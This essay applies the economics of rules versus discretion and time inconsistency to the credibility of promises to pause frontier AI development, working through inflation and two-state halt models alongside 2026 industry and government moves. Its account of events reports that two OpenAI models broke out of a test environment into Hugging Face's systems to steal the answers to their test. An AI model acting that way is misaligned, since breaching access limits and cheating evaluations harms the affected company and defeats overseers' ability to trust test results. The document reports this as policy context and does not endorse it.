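# Rules versus discretion in monetary policy and the credibility of commitments to pause AI development

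## Rules, discretion and the promise to halt AI development

Rules versus discretion is a debate in economics about whether a government should bind itself in advance to a course of action or decide each time what seems best. Most of the debate concerns monetary policy, the management of interest rates and the money supply, because a government that promises low inflation often has reasons later to allow more of it. The same argument applies wherever one party makes a promise, others decide what to do in light of it, and the first party can then change its mind. A state may be in this position if it promises to stop developing the most capable AI systems and a rival will stop too only if it believes the promise.

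In this debate, *discretion* means choosing the best action afresh each time, with no binding promise about later choices. A *rule* is a binding instruction for future action. It can be simple, prescribing the same action whatever the circumstances, or contingent, setting out in advance how the action varies with them. *Commitment* is whatever makes the instruction binding, such as a law, a treaty or serious consequences for breaking it. *Credibility* is the degree to which others expect the promiser to keep a promise and act on that expectation, so even a sincere government can lack it.

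### The flood plain

The modern form of the argument comes from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who illustrated it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) with houses on a flood plain. Suppose that the best outcome for society is for nobody to build there, but that if houses do go up, the best response is to protect them with dams and levees, expensive as these are. The government announces that it will build no flood defences. If people believed the announcement, they would live elsewhere, and the government would never have to act on it. But people can work out that once the houses exist, the government will prefer paying for levees to letting the houses flood. So they build, and the army's engineers then put up the levees. The country ends up with houses in the wrong place and a bill for protecting them, both of which the government would have avoided if it had been able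 to bind itself to its announcement.

Refusing to build levees was the government's best plan on the day of the announcement. Once people had moved in, it no longer was, even though the government and its aims were the same. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, and it arises here without anyone being foolish or dishonest.

The flood plain promise fails because nobody believes it, but people do believe the promise in the paper's other everyday example, patents. An inventor spends years and money on a new product because the law promises a temporary monopoly. Once the product exists, it is efficient to withhold the patent and let everyone make the product. The *temptation* is what a promiser gains by breaking a promise after others have relied on it, and here it is large. Yet Kydland and Prescott observe that few people would seriously recommend giving in to it. Economists instead ask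 how long patents should last, comparing possible rules by the incentives each creates.

Kydland and Prescott's general result is that discretion can produce a worse outcome than a rule even when the policymaker shares society's goals and understands how policy works. This was a new argument for rules. Milton Friedman had argued in 1948 that rules were needed because officials know too little about when their measures take effect and how strongly. Kydland and Prescott assumed officials who do know these things and who consider the whole future when they choose. Discretion can still do worse because people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow, and nothing makes tomorrow's policymaker consider how those expectations affected what people did earlier.

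Two periods are enough to show it. Write π₂ for the government's policy in the second period, x₁ and x₂ for what people do in the first and second, and S for the welfare of society. People choose x₁ with an eye to the π₂ they expect. A policymaker with discretion picks π₂ when x₁ already lies in the past, and so treats it as fixed. The best plan made at the outset would also count this term:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

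The first factor measures how much people's early choices respond to later policy. The second measures how much those early choices affect welfare, both directly and through what people do afterwards. Discretion yields the best plan only if one of these factors is zero, either because people do not look ahead or because their early choices make no difference to welfare. Neither factor is zero in the flood plain example. The argument holds even if people are poor forecasters, as long as they have some idea of how the government will react.

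Kydland and Prescott apply their argument mainly to inflation, where discretion makes prices rise faster without reducing unemployment. They discuss uncertainty only briefly, noting that a rule can cope with surprises if it makes each action depend on things that anyone can observe. Such a contingent rule solves the problem in theory, but in practice somebody has to list the relevant circumstances beforehand, and much of the later dispute over rules and discretion is about whether anybody can.

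Economists have since proposed several solutions. Some looked to reputation, which a government builds by keeping its word and can lose by breaking it. Others favoured delegating the decision to a body, usually an independent central bank, whose goals or incentives differ from the government's. Work on policy rules produced formulas for setting interest rates, and from the 1990s many central banks adopted inflation targeting, which combines a public inflation target with some freedom over how to reach it.

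### What a halt would be

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building stronger ones. A *halt*, or pause, is a required stop to the training or development of frontier AI, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The *pause clause* is the text that sets out when the halt starts, who decides and how it ends. It may be part of a treaty, a charter, a law or a company's own policy. A halt is stricter than a slowdown, in which training continues more slowly. It also differs from a ban on releasing a finished model, which leaves the developer free to train the next one.

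The flood plain problem has two counterparts in a halt to AI development, one domestic and one international. Domestically, if AI companies and their investors expect the halt to be short, or expect the government to back down, they have good reason to keep buying chips and building data centres in the meantime. The more they build, the harder it is for the government to maintain the halt, so it ends early, as they expected. Internationally, a state that stops because it trusts its rival's promise to stop gives that rival a chance to pull ahead, and a state that foresees this may never stop.

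Kydland and Prescott mention a law against building on the flood plain, which works whether or not anyone believes what the government says about levees. A government can pass a similar law to halt AI development by its own companies, but it cannot legislate for another state, so a halt between rivals depends much more on the promise itself.

### Where matters stand in late 2026

Calls for a pause go back at least to 2023, but the leading developers mostly kept away from them until the summer of 2026. In June the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into its systems. Scientific American reported that the company also suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause development, loosely modeled on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but gave few specifics. The company was worried about *recursive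 self-improvement*, in which AI systems take over designing their successors and each generation builds the next one faster.

The worry became more concrete in July, when two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. A public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", followed a week of alarm inside the industry. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes its first signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The statement was narrower than its reception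 suggested, because it did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the ability to pause rather than a pause itself.

Experts who spoke to Nolan explained the appeal to Washington by saying that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Kydland and Prescott would have recognised the argument. In its safety policy, OpenAI defines a "critical" level of risk at which it pledges to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside specialists thought that the Hugging Face break-in might have reached that level, but by the end of July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. A promise like this is close to discretion, because the company alone judges whether the condition has been met and others have only its judgement to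 rely on.

In September the heads of the companies went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. He argued that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, as AI took on more of the work of building AI, and that perhaps within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as OpenAI's had could do catastrophic damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI endorsed the call within a day or so, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya was skeptical, calling it a case for concentrating power in Anthropic's hands.

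Amodei was not proposing a halt. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; it means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that somebody independent can check whether they keep their commitments. Anthropic bound itself to this at once, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.
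2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

For the third step, Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release for risks such as cyberattack, possibly through a global standards body. A "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves would be harder still, and a full pause would be the hardest. Amodei defended the speed limit by saying that a state which slows from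 extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up little strategic advantage, and compared it to Cold War caps on missiles, which left each side its deterrent. That argument addresses what a state loses by keeping the agreement, but credibility also depends on how much it could gain by breaking the agreement while the other side obeyed.

President Donald Trump, by contrast, opposed the calls to slow down, and the White House does not want to lose its lead over China. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the commitment relies on independent audits and internal controls and leaves the industry to regulate itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,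 summarizes the terms bluntly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Washington does sometimes intervene. In early summer it restricted some frontier models and let others through, with few published rules. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its own. The government can evidently stop a release when it chooses, but companies and foreign states have little basis for predicting when it will do so next.

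After a three-day summit in Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel could help each side find out quickly what has gone wrong in the other's laboratories, but the talks have produced no limits on development.

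Anthropic made the most specific promise of the autumn. On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Meanwhile Anthropic, which had withdrawn an earlier pause pledge that same year, adopted a small version of the limit itself. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After seeing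 the 14-day figure, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h.

The waiting period has the form of a simple rule because it applies to every such model in all circumstances. The commitment to it is weak, however, because Anthropic adopted it "as an experiment" and can end it. Amodei leaves a full stop to discretion. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Outsiders cannot tell in advance what would change the company's mind. Among government measures, the speed limit was still only a proposal for legislation at the end of November, and neither the White House commitment nor the channel with China requires anyone to halt.

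Anyone drafting or assessing a binding halt to AI development faces three questions. When does a rule make the halt credible, and when do others doubt it for reasons no rule can remove? When do the drawbacks of a rigid rule outweigh the credibility it adds, in a field that may look quite different a year after the rule is drafted? And how can one text combine rules and discretion so that a rival can rely on it and its drafters can still keep to it when circumstances change?

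## Checking whether a rule can solve the problem

A binding rule can make a state's promise to halt AI development credible if its rival doubts the promise because the state may later want to resume. But the rule cannot stop a rival that intends to keep developing frontier AI regardless, and in that case it may leave the state that adopted it worse off. The difference is easiest to see by starting with a model of inflation simple enough to solve by hand. Much of that model also applies to a halt, though some of its more reassuring results do not.

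### The inflation model

The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the model from an example in Kydland and Prescott's paper. Many firms and workers agree on wages based on the inflation they expect, and then the government chooses the inflation rate. If inflation is higher than they expected, wages buy less, so labour costs firms less in real terms. They hire more of it, and output rises above its normal level for a while. If inflation matches their expectations, output stays at its normal level.

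The government dislikes inflation but would also like more output than the economy normally produces. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, trace this wish to factors such as income taxes and unemployment benefits, which lead people to work less than would be best for everyone, so the public shares the wish. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, estimate that with US public debt at about $1 trillion in 1981, each percentage point of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, roughly what it raised in a year by creating money.

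In its quadratic form, the model combines the two aims in a single loss, which the government wants to keep as small as possible:

Loss = p² + λ(p − e − k)²

Here p is inflation, e is the inflation people expected, k is the extra output the government wants, and λ (lambda) is the weight it gives to output compared with inflation. Output rises above normal only by the amount of surprise inflation, p − e. Because the misses are squared, a large one counts for much more than a small one. In the examples below, λ and k both equal 1.

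In the first case, a government has promised zero inflation under a binding rule. People believe the promise, so p and e are both zero and the loss is 0 + (0 − 0 − 1)² = 1. The entire loss comes from the extra output the government wants but does not get.

A government with discretion chooses p after people have formed their expectations, so it treats e as fixed. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to p to zero gives its best choice:

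p = λ(e + k)/(1 + λ)

With λ = k = 1, this is (e + 1)/2. If people expect no inflation, the government chooses 0.5. But people can do the same calculation, so they would expect 0.5, and the government would then choose 0.75. Expected and actual inflation match only when both equal λk, which is 1. At that point the government no longer gains from surprising people. The loss is 1² + (1 − 1 − 1)² = 2, and output is no higher than under the rule.

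The government does best if it promises zero inflation, people believe it, and it then breaks the promise. It chooses inflation of 0.5, and its loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

| What the government does | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a promise that people believe | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeps a binding rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses discretion, as people expect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

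A government cannot count on the loss of 0.5, because that outcome depends on fooling people who understand its incentives. The possibility of that outcome also makes its promise of zero inflation hard to believe, so the government ends up with a loss of 2. A binding rule removes the chance to cheat and lowers the loss to 1.

### When reputation is enough

Without a binding rule, a government may still keep its promise for fear of losing people's trust. In Barro and Gordon's simple model of this fear, people believe the promise as long as the government did what they expected last time. After a breach, they expect discretionary inflation for one period and then trust the government again. A breach therefore lowers the government's loss from 1 to 0.5 today and raises it from 1 to 2 in the next period.

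Let δ (delta) be the weight that the government gives to the next period compared with the present one. A government with a weight of 1 cares equally about both, and one with a weight of 0 cares only about today. The promise holds if the later cost is at least as large as the immediate gain:

δ × (2 − 1) ≥ 1 − 0.5

So δ must be at least 0.5. For other values of λ and k, the gain from a breach is λ²k²/(1 + λ) and the later cost is δλ²k², which gives the general condition

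δ ≥ 1/(1 + λ)

The extra output the government wants, k, drops out because a larger k increases both the gain from a breach and the loss from the distrust that follows by the same proportion.

This threshold depends on the shape of the loss function. In their 1983 paper, Barro and Gordon assumed that each additional point of surprise inflation is worth as much as the last. The gain from breaking a promise of zero inflation then equals the undiscounted cost of one period of distrust, so a government will break that promise if δ, the weight it gives the next period relative to the present one, is below 1. Reputation can still support a weaker promise. The lowest inflation rate that people will believe is (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) times the discretionary rate, or about 5 percent of it when δ is 0.9.

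Weaker promises help in the quadratic version too. If δ is only 0.3, reputation cannot hold inflation at zero, but it can hold it at 0.25 because breaking that promise gains less. The loss is then about 1.06, compared with 1 under a binding rule. By analogy, a promise between two states to slow AI development might be credible even if a promise to stop it is not.

How long people distrust the government after a breach also matters. If they never trusted it again, the smallest δ at which it would keep its promise of zero inflation would fall from 0.5 to one third. If it could win back trust at once, concern for its reputation would not deter a breach. Barro and Gordon showed that harsher distrust deters better, but they had no satisfactory way to predict how long distrust would last.

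They also expected governments to give the future less weight in wartime. A halt that depended on reputation alone might therefore be weakest during a confrontation between the two states.

A known end date causes a different problem. In the last period the government has no later distrust to fear, so it breaks its promise, and people expect this. It therefore has no reputation to protect in the period before, and breaks its promise then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so no promise is credible at any point. A halt with a fixed expiry date has this weakness if nothing follows it. But Barro and Gordon note that reputation can survive a known end date if people are unsure what the policymaker wants, because each action then gives them some evidence about it.

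### A halt between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed in principle to stop developing frontier AI. B decides first whether to halt. A sees B's choice and then decides whether to halt or to race, which means to keep developing. The table gives A's payoffs, where a higher number is better. The numbers are invented, like those in the inflation model.

| | A halts | A races |
|---|---|---|
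| B halts | 3 | 4 |
| B races | 0 | 1 |

Once B has halted, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by halting, so it does better to race. B can see this and will race from the start unless it is willing to fall behind. A then races too and gets 1, instead of the 3 it would have had from a joint halt, because it was free to race and B knew it.

Suppose a simple rule binds A to halt no matter what happens. If B wants a joint halt and worries only about falling behind, the rule removes that worry, so B halts and A's payoff rises from 1 to 3. Like the government in the flood plain example, A gains by giving up its freedom to respond later. But if B wants to race no matter what A does, B races while A halts, and A's payoff falls from 1 to 0.

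A will seldom be certain which kind of rival it faces. Let r be the probability that B's choice depends on A's. The simple rule gives A an average payoff of 3r, compared with 1 under discretion, so it is worth having if r is above one third. This threshold is low because halting alone leaves A only one point worse off than racing alongside B. If halting alone were catastrophic, with a payoff of −10, A would need to be about 85 percent sure that B's choice depended on its own before committing to the rule.

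A contingent rule would be safer. It could require A to halt if B has halted and leave A free if B has not. A still gets 3 if B's choice depends on A's, and gets 1 if B races regardless, so on these numbers A never does worse than under discretion. However, the rule works only if A can tell whether B has really stopped.

### Time inconsistency and collective action

Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that time inconsistency arises only when people look ahead to later policy and their early choices affect others. A rival that would halt if it trusted A meets both conditions. A rival that races regardless does not look ahead to A's later policy, so a rule cannot work by changing what it expects.

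The second kind of rival creates a *collective action problem*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a joint halt to a joint race. If B has the same payoffs as A, B will race even when it is certain that A will halt, because it gets 4 for racing and 3 for halting. A side that adopts a simple rule alone gets 0, but if rules bind both sides, each gets 3.

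A's contingent rule would solve this problem if B had to move first and could not change its mind, because B would know that racing would lead A to race as well, so it would compare 3 with 1 and halt. But a real halt would last for months or years, and B could restart while A was still stopped. The rule then works only to the extent that A can detect the restart and respond before it has fallen far behind. Only inspection, a penalty or a rule that binds B rather than A can reduce what B gains by restarting.

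The test in *Time Consistency*, a primer on the economics blog Money and Banking, is whether a future policymaker has both the means and the motive to break the commitment. Someone drafting a halt should also ask whether the rival would stop if it were certain that the drafter's side would. If so, a binding rule on the drafter's side is very useful. If not, the drafter would do better to work on the rival's incentives, since more certainty about the drafter's side would only make racing safer for the rival.

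AI companies' argument against slowing down alone is mostly about collective action, since less cautious competitors would carry on even if they fully believed a promise to slow down. Collective action and credibility problems can also occur together. One developer may have to bind itself before another will consider halting, and the second may still need a reason not to cheat afterwards.

### How a halt differs from inflation

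In the inflation model, the government deals with many wage-setters, none of whom can influence policy alone or is trying to beat the government. They only want to forecast inflation correctly, and high inflation hurts them along with everyone else. In an agreement to pause AI development, a rival state is also tempted to break the agreement. It can threaten, bargain or pretend to comply, and it may see the other side's restraint as an opportunity.

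One advantage of having a single rival is that the two governments can write the consequences of a breach into their agreement. Nobody can negotiate with millions of wage-setters over how long they will distrust a central bank after surprise inflation, which is partly why Barro and Gordon could not say how severe the punishment would be.

Another difference is that a state may be unable to tell whether its rival is still training models, whereas people in the basic model learn what inflation was and can tell at once whether the government kept its word. Stokey uses work by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe on central banks to describe what happens to reputation when actions are hidden. Suppose a bank promises to limit money growth, but the public sees only inflation, which also moves for reasons outside the bank's control. People have to pick a level of inflation above which they stop trusting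 the bank. Sooner or later bad luck pushes inflation past that level, and trust breaks down even though the bank has kept its promise.

The bank can avoid such accidents by promising a fixed exchange rate, which anyone can check. Inflation will be less steady if foreign prices fluctuate a good deal, but Atkeson and Kehoe found that a bank without a binding commitment should accept somewhat larger fluctuations in return for a promise that is easy to check. The drafters of a halt face a similar choice. A limit on something visible, such as the operation of very large data centres, might last longer than a limit on dangerous research itself, even though it would match the danger less closely. If compliance is hard to observe, a false alarm could end a halt that both sides were observing, so verification is central to any agreement between rivals.

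Halts also offer few repetitions, while a central bank makes decisions year after year. Reputation works in the halt game as it does in the inflation model, provided that B is willing to halt when it trusts A. If A breaks its word, it gains 1 today (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in the next period if B responds by racing, so the promise again holds if δ is at least 0.5. But a central bank that surprises the public this year still faces distrust the next, whereas a state that breaks a halt might gain a lead so decisive that its rival's distrust no longer matters.

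As an illustration, suppose that a breach produces such a lead with probability q and so ends the game. Otherwise it costs A one period of trust, as before. A now expects to suffer the punishment only with probability 1 − q. If δ is 0.9, the promise holds in either model only if

0.9 × (1 − q) ≥ 0.5

so reputation fails once q exceeds about 0.44. A government that gives the future 90 percent of the weight it gives the present is fairly patient, and a coin-flip chance of a decisive lead would still be enough to make it break its word.

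Nobody knows the value of q, and the threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. The calculation assumes that a decisive lead spares A the punishment but leaves it no better off afterwards than a joint halt would have. If A instead kept its payoff of 4 in every later period, reputation would fail once q passed about 0.07. If the rival never trusted A again after a failed attempt, the threshold would rise to about 0.63. Reputation therefore does little to support a halt if people in government believe that a short sprint could win a decisive lead, whether or not they are right.

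### Whether restraint needs a rule at all

Some economists think the inflation model is wrong about central bankers. Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that a central bank will not necessarily produce too much inflation just because nothing binds it. In *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?* (1996), he agreed that central bankers would like more output than normal, so that k is above zero. He suggested that the Federal Reserve would have preferred unemployment of 4 to 4.5 percent to the 5.5 to 6 percent of the time, if this caused no inflation. But he argued that thoughtful central bankers understand that chasing the extra output fails on average, because people come to expect the inflation. They therefore respond systematically to events, as if bound by a rule, without trying to exploit people's expectations.

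Woodford (1999), in *How Should Monetary Policy Be Conducted*, attributes another version of this "just do it" view to Alan Blinder, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve from 1994 to 1996. A central bank can aim only for the normal level of output, so that it never has the temptation that McCallum's central banker must resist. In the model, this means setting k to zero, which makes discretionary inflation, λk, zero too.

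Experience gives them some support. Blinder (2019) recalled in *What does Jerome Powell know that William McChesney Martin didn't* that if the Fed had a policy rule during his time in office, "no one ever bothered to tell me about it." Staff showed the committee the interest rates implied by several versions of a well-known formula, but these differed by one to two percentage points at meetings where members were arguing over a quarter of a point. Inflation still averaged only 2.0 percent a year from 1990 to the late 2010s, according to Money and Banking, compared with 5.2 percent between 1965 and 1989, although the Fed announced no numerical target until 2012.

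That record does not settle the matter, because a central bank that valued its reputation highly enough would have behaved the same way. In the model, a central banker whom people trust can cut the loss from 1 to 0.5 with a surprise. If the banker wants the extra output but declines it to protect later expectations, the motive is reputation and the condition on δ applies. A banker who declines it for any other reason has aims that the model leaves out, and the public needs some way to learn of them.

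McCallum's view also revives an older objection to rules. Fischer (1988) points out in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* that before 1977, discretion seemed bound to do at least as well as any rule, since officials could follow a good rule voluntarily and drop it when circumstances changed. The time-inconsistency argument answered that objection.

Paul Volcker, who became chairman of the Fed in 1979, evidently did not think willpower was enough. Blinder quotes Volcker's memoir, in which Volcker explains that the Fed adopted targets for money growth because they imposed "an internal discipline that had been lacking" and officials were "lashed to the mast". This counts against the idea that determined central bankers can do without a commitment. Still, the commitment was loose enough that the Fed could abandon the targets in 1982, once inflation was coming down, without losing its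 credibility.

Blinder's version is also incomplete, because discretion can do harm even when k is zero. Woodford gives the example of a temporary rise in costs. A central bank that can commit promises to hold output slightly below normal for several quarters afterwards, and firms that expect this raise their prices less in the meantime. Firms know that a bank with discretion would have no reason to hold output down once the rise in costs was over, so they raise prices more. In Woodford's calculation, the expected loss is 0.84 under discretion and 0.65 under commitment.

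Stokey considers a case in which far-sighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random. People have to allow for the chance of a short-sighted government, which makes a far-sighted government's task harder even while it is in office. If short-sighted governments are likely enough, a simple rule that is hard to change does more good by restraining them than harm by restricting far-sighted ones.

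Whittaker (2001) defends reliance on reputation on different grounds. People would need a great deal of data to learn to forecast policy as accurately as the standard model assumes, so they are more likely to go by past inflation. The time inconsistency problem then disappears, because high inflation today directly raises expectations for tomorrow, which gives a central bank that cares about its reputation good reason to keep inflation low. A state assessing a rival's promise to halt AI development has hardly any record to go by, so it is more likely to study what the rival stands to gain.

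McCallum's argument doesn't apply well to a halt in AI development. Central bankers can conclude that surprises are futile because the public adjusts and the gain disappears. But a state that breaks a halt may need to succeed only once, so a thoughtful leader might conclude that breaking it is worthwhile.

Blinder's version is more useful. Suppose A's leaders think unsafe AI is so dangerous that racing alone is worth only 2 to them, less than the 3 from a joint halt. They will then stay halted without any rule, but will have difficulty showing B that they mean it. B also has to consider whether A's next government will see the danger the same way, because the current leaders' convictions are not enough to sustain a halt beyond an election. This is Stokey's point about successors.

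McCallum's second argument casts doubt on solving the problem by writing a rule. If nothing truly binds a government, a contract with its central bank only moves the temptation to the government, which can decline to enforce the contract. The blog Money and Banking makes the same point about laws that forbid the rescue of large banks. A later legislature will repeal such a law if the alternative in a crisis is financial collapse, and banks take risks expecting it to do so. The blog therefore recommends making a bank's failure less disastrous, for instance by requiring banks to hold enough capital to absorb their own losses.

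A law against resuming AI development has a similar weakness. A's payoff of 0 for halting alone represents how A would fare if it kept the rule while B raced. The worse that outcome looks, the harder it is for B to believe that A would keep the rule once A suspected B of racing. Anything that makes the outcome less severe, such as early warning or the ability to catch up quickly, would make A's promise to halt easier to believe.

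## Weighing credibility against lost flexibility

A binding rule makes a government's promise believable by taking away its power to change course. In the inflation model so far, nothing unexpected happened, so the government could use that power only to break its promise. Once the model includes unexpected events, a simple rule also keeps the government from responding to them, and sometimes that loss outweighs the gain in credibility.

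### Adding shocks to the model

A *shock* is an unforeseen change that alters which action is best. Let s be a shock to output, such as a bad harvest or a jump in the price of oil, that arrives after people have set their wages but before the government chooses inflation. Shocks average zero, and their variance, V, measures how large they tend to be. With the other symbols unchanged, the loss becomes

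Loss = p² + λ(p − e + s − k)²

In a recession where s is −2, and λ and k still equal 1, a government bound to zero inflation cannot respond, and its loss is (−2 − 1)² = 9. Under discretion, people still expect inflation of 1. The government chooses inflation of 2 to soften the recession, and its loss is 2² + (2 − 1 − 2 − 1)² = 8. Discretion therefore does better in this recession, although it also brings inflation in ordinary years.

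A fair comparison has to average over all the shocks that might occur. Under the simple rule, p and e are both zero, so the loss is λ(s − k)². Since s² averages V and s itself averages zero, the expected loss is

Simple rule: λ(V + k²)

A government with discretion takes e and s as given and chooses p = λ(e + k − s)/(1 + λ). People cannot foresee s, so they expect inflation of λk. Actual inflation is then λk − λs/(1 + λ), and substituting this into the loss gives

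Discretion: λ(1 + λ)k² + λV/(1 + λ)

An ideal contingent rule would keep the response to shocks and remove the inflation that people expect. It prescribes p = −λs/(1 + λ), which averages zero, and its expected loss is

Ideal contingent rule: λk² + λV/(1 + λ)

Compared with this ideal, discretion costs an extra λ²k² because of the temptation to inflate. The simple rule costs an extra λ²V/(1 + λ) because the government cannot respond to shocks. The simple rule therefore beats discretion exactly when

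V < (1 + λ)k²

With λ and k equal to 1, the two are level when V is 2.

| Variance of shocks, V | Simple rule | Discretion | Ideal contingent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

In *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (1995), the economists Joseph Haubrich and Joseph Ritter use the same model in different notation and also compare the losses in a single year, after the shock has arrived. Discretion gives the smaller loss that year if s² is greater than (1 + λ)k². Even a rule that is better on average will therefore look wrong when shocks are large, and a government may drop it then, as Argentina dropped its currency peg in the crisis of 2001–02. A middle course is to delegate policy to a central bank that dislikes inflation more than the government does, which gives lower average inflation but a weaker response to shocks.

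The formula for discretion also assumes that the government responds to shocks competently. Stokey suspects that many of the worst policy mistakes come from incompetence or pressure from special interests rather than from time inconsistency. A government prone to such mistakes would gain less from discretion than the table shows.

### Temptation and uncertainty in a halt

For a halt to AI development, k is the temptation to resume after a rival has stopped, and V is the uncertainty about whether halting will still be right when the time comes. Nobody has measured either, but we can say what would raise them.

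A state's temptation to break a pause secretly grows as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, because each month of secret development then gives it a larger lead. The temptation is also stronger if a rival would take a long time to notice, or if halted companies keep their chips and data centres ready for use, since the state could then restart quickly. It is weaker if the state's leaders fear the systems they would be building.

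Researchers might find a dependable way to make stronger models safe, which would remove the reason for the halt. More efficient training methods might let developers do on a small computer what the drafters thought required a very large one, and the halt would then prevent little. The rival might restart in secret. Each of these is more likely over three years than over three months, so the temptation to break the halt must be stronger to justify a long commitment than a short one.

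In the model, the common objection that AI changes too fast for rules holds only if faster progress increases uncertainty by more than it increases temptation. If faster progress doubles both the temptation and the typical size of a shock, k² and V both become four times as large, and whichever arrangement was better before is still better. The condition may hold for a halt that defines frontier AI by a technical measure likely to go out of date, but it is less likely to hold for one that covers all large-scale training.

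The inequality is misleading in one respect, because the quadratic loss treats errors in either direction as equally bad. Ending a halt a year too late delays any benefits of the technology, but ending it a year too early might cause irreversible harm, which would justify keeping the rule at higher levels of uncertainty than the model allows. However, a state that stays halted while its rival races could also suffer permanent harm, so a drafter has to judge which error is more likely as well as which is worse.

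### Why the ideal contingent rule is out of reach

The ideal contingent rule has the lowest expected loss in every row of the table, but one obstacle to writing it is that drafters cannot foresee everything. Haubrich and Ritter (1992) observe in *Commitment as Irreversible Investment* that governments bind themselves by means ranging from campaign promises to constitutions, none of which can provide for every possible circumstance.

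Even if the drafters think of every circumstance, outsiders may be unable to tell which one has arisen. The economist Matthew Canzoneri analysed this problem for central banks in *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (1984). He begins with a familiar dispute over why the money supply has grown faster than the Federal Reserve had announced. The Fed explains that people want to hold more money than usual and that it is supplying the extra to keep prices stable. Its critics reply that it is inflating the economy to create jobs. In this scenario, nobody outside the Fed can settle the argument, because its forecast of the demand for money is private information.

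A rule allowing extra money whenever demand for it rises would be ideal if everyone could observe that demand. If the public cannot observe it, the Fed decides when the rule allows extra money, and people cannot tell a broken promise from an honest response to a shock.

A clause that lets a state resume development "once its models are safe" has the same defect if the evidence comes from tests inside its own laboratories, because a rival would see the state restart but could not check its stated reason. OpenAI's pledge to pause at a "critical" level of risk also has this defect.

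The case for discretion largely disappears if the Fed knows nothing that the public does not. As the economist Patrick Kehoe explained in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion*, society can then work out the best policy as well as the Fed can and tell it what to do. Similarly, any relevant fact that inspectors can confirm could be written into the rules of an AI halt, so only facts they cannot confirm give a reason to leave the state free to judge.

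Inspection may also make a state more willing to bind itself. Balke and Haslag (1989), in *Asymmetric Information and the Role of Fed Watching*, modelled a public that spends money on studying the central bank's intentions. Better forecasts leave the bank less to gain from surprises, and once they are accurate enough, the bank prefers a fixed rule to discretion. The bank's secret in this model is how much it currently cares about growth compared with inflation, whereas in Canzoneri's it is a forecast. Rivals in an AI halt would have to worry about both kinds of secret, since each may hide what it knows about its models as well as what it intends to do.

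Even with perfect information, a government would need something to bind it to the contingent rule. In a mild boom where s is 1, and with λ and k equal to 1, the ideal rule prescribes inflation of −0.5 and the loss is 0.5, whereas leaving inflation at zero would reduce that year's loss to zero. Haubrich and Ritter show that the government should still follow the rule, because an exception for mild booms would raise expected inflation, and the damage in other years would exceed the gain. A state bound by a well-written contingent halt would likewise sometimes have to comply when the terms were inconvenient.

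### A cap with freedom below it

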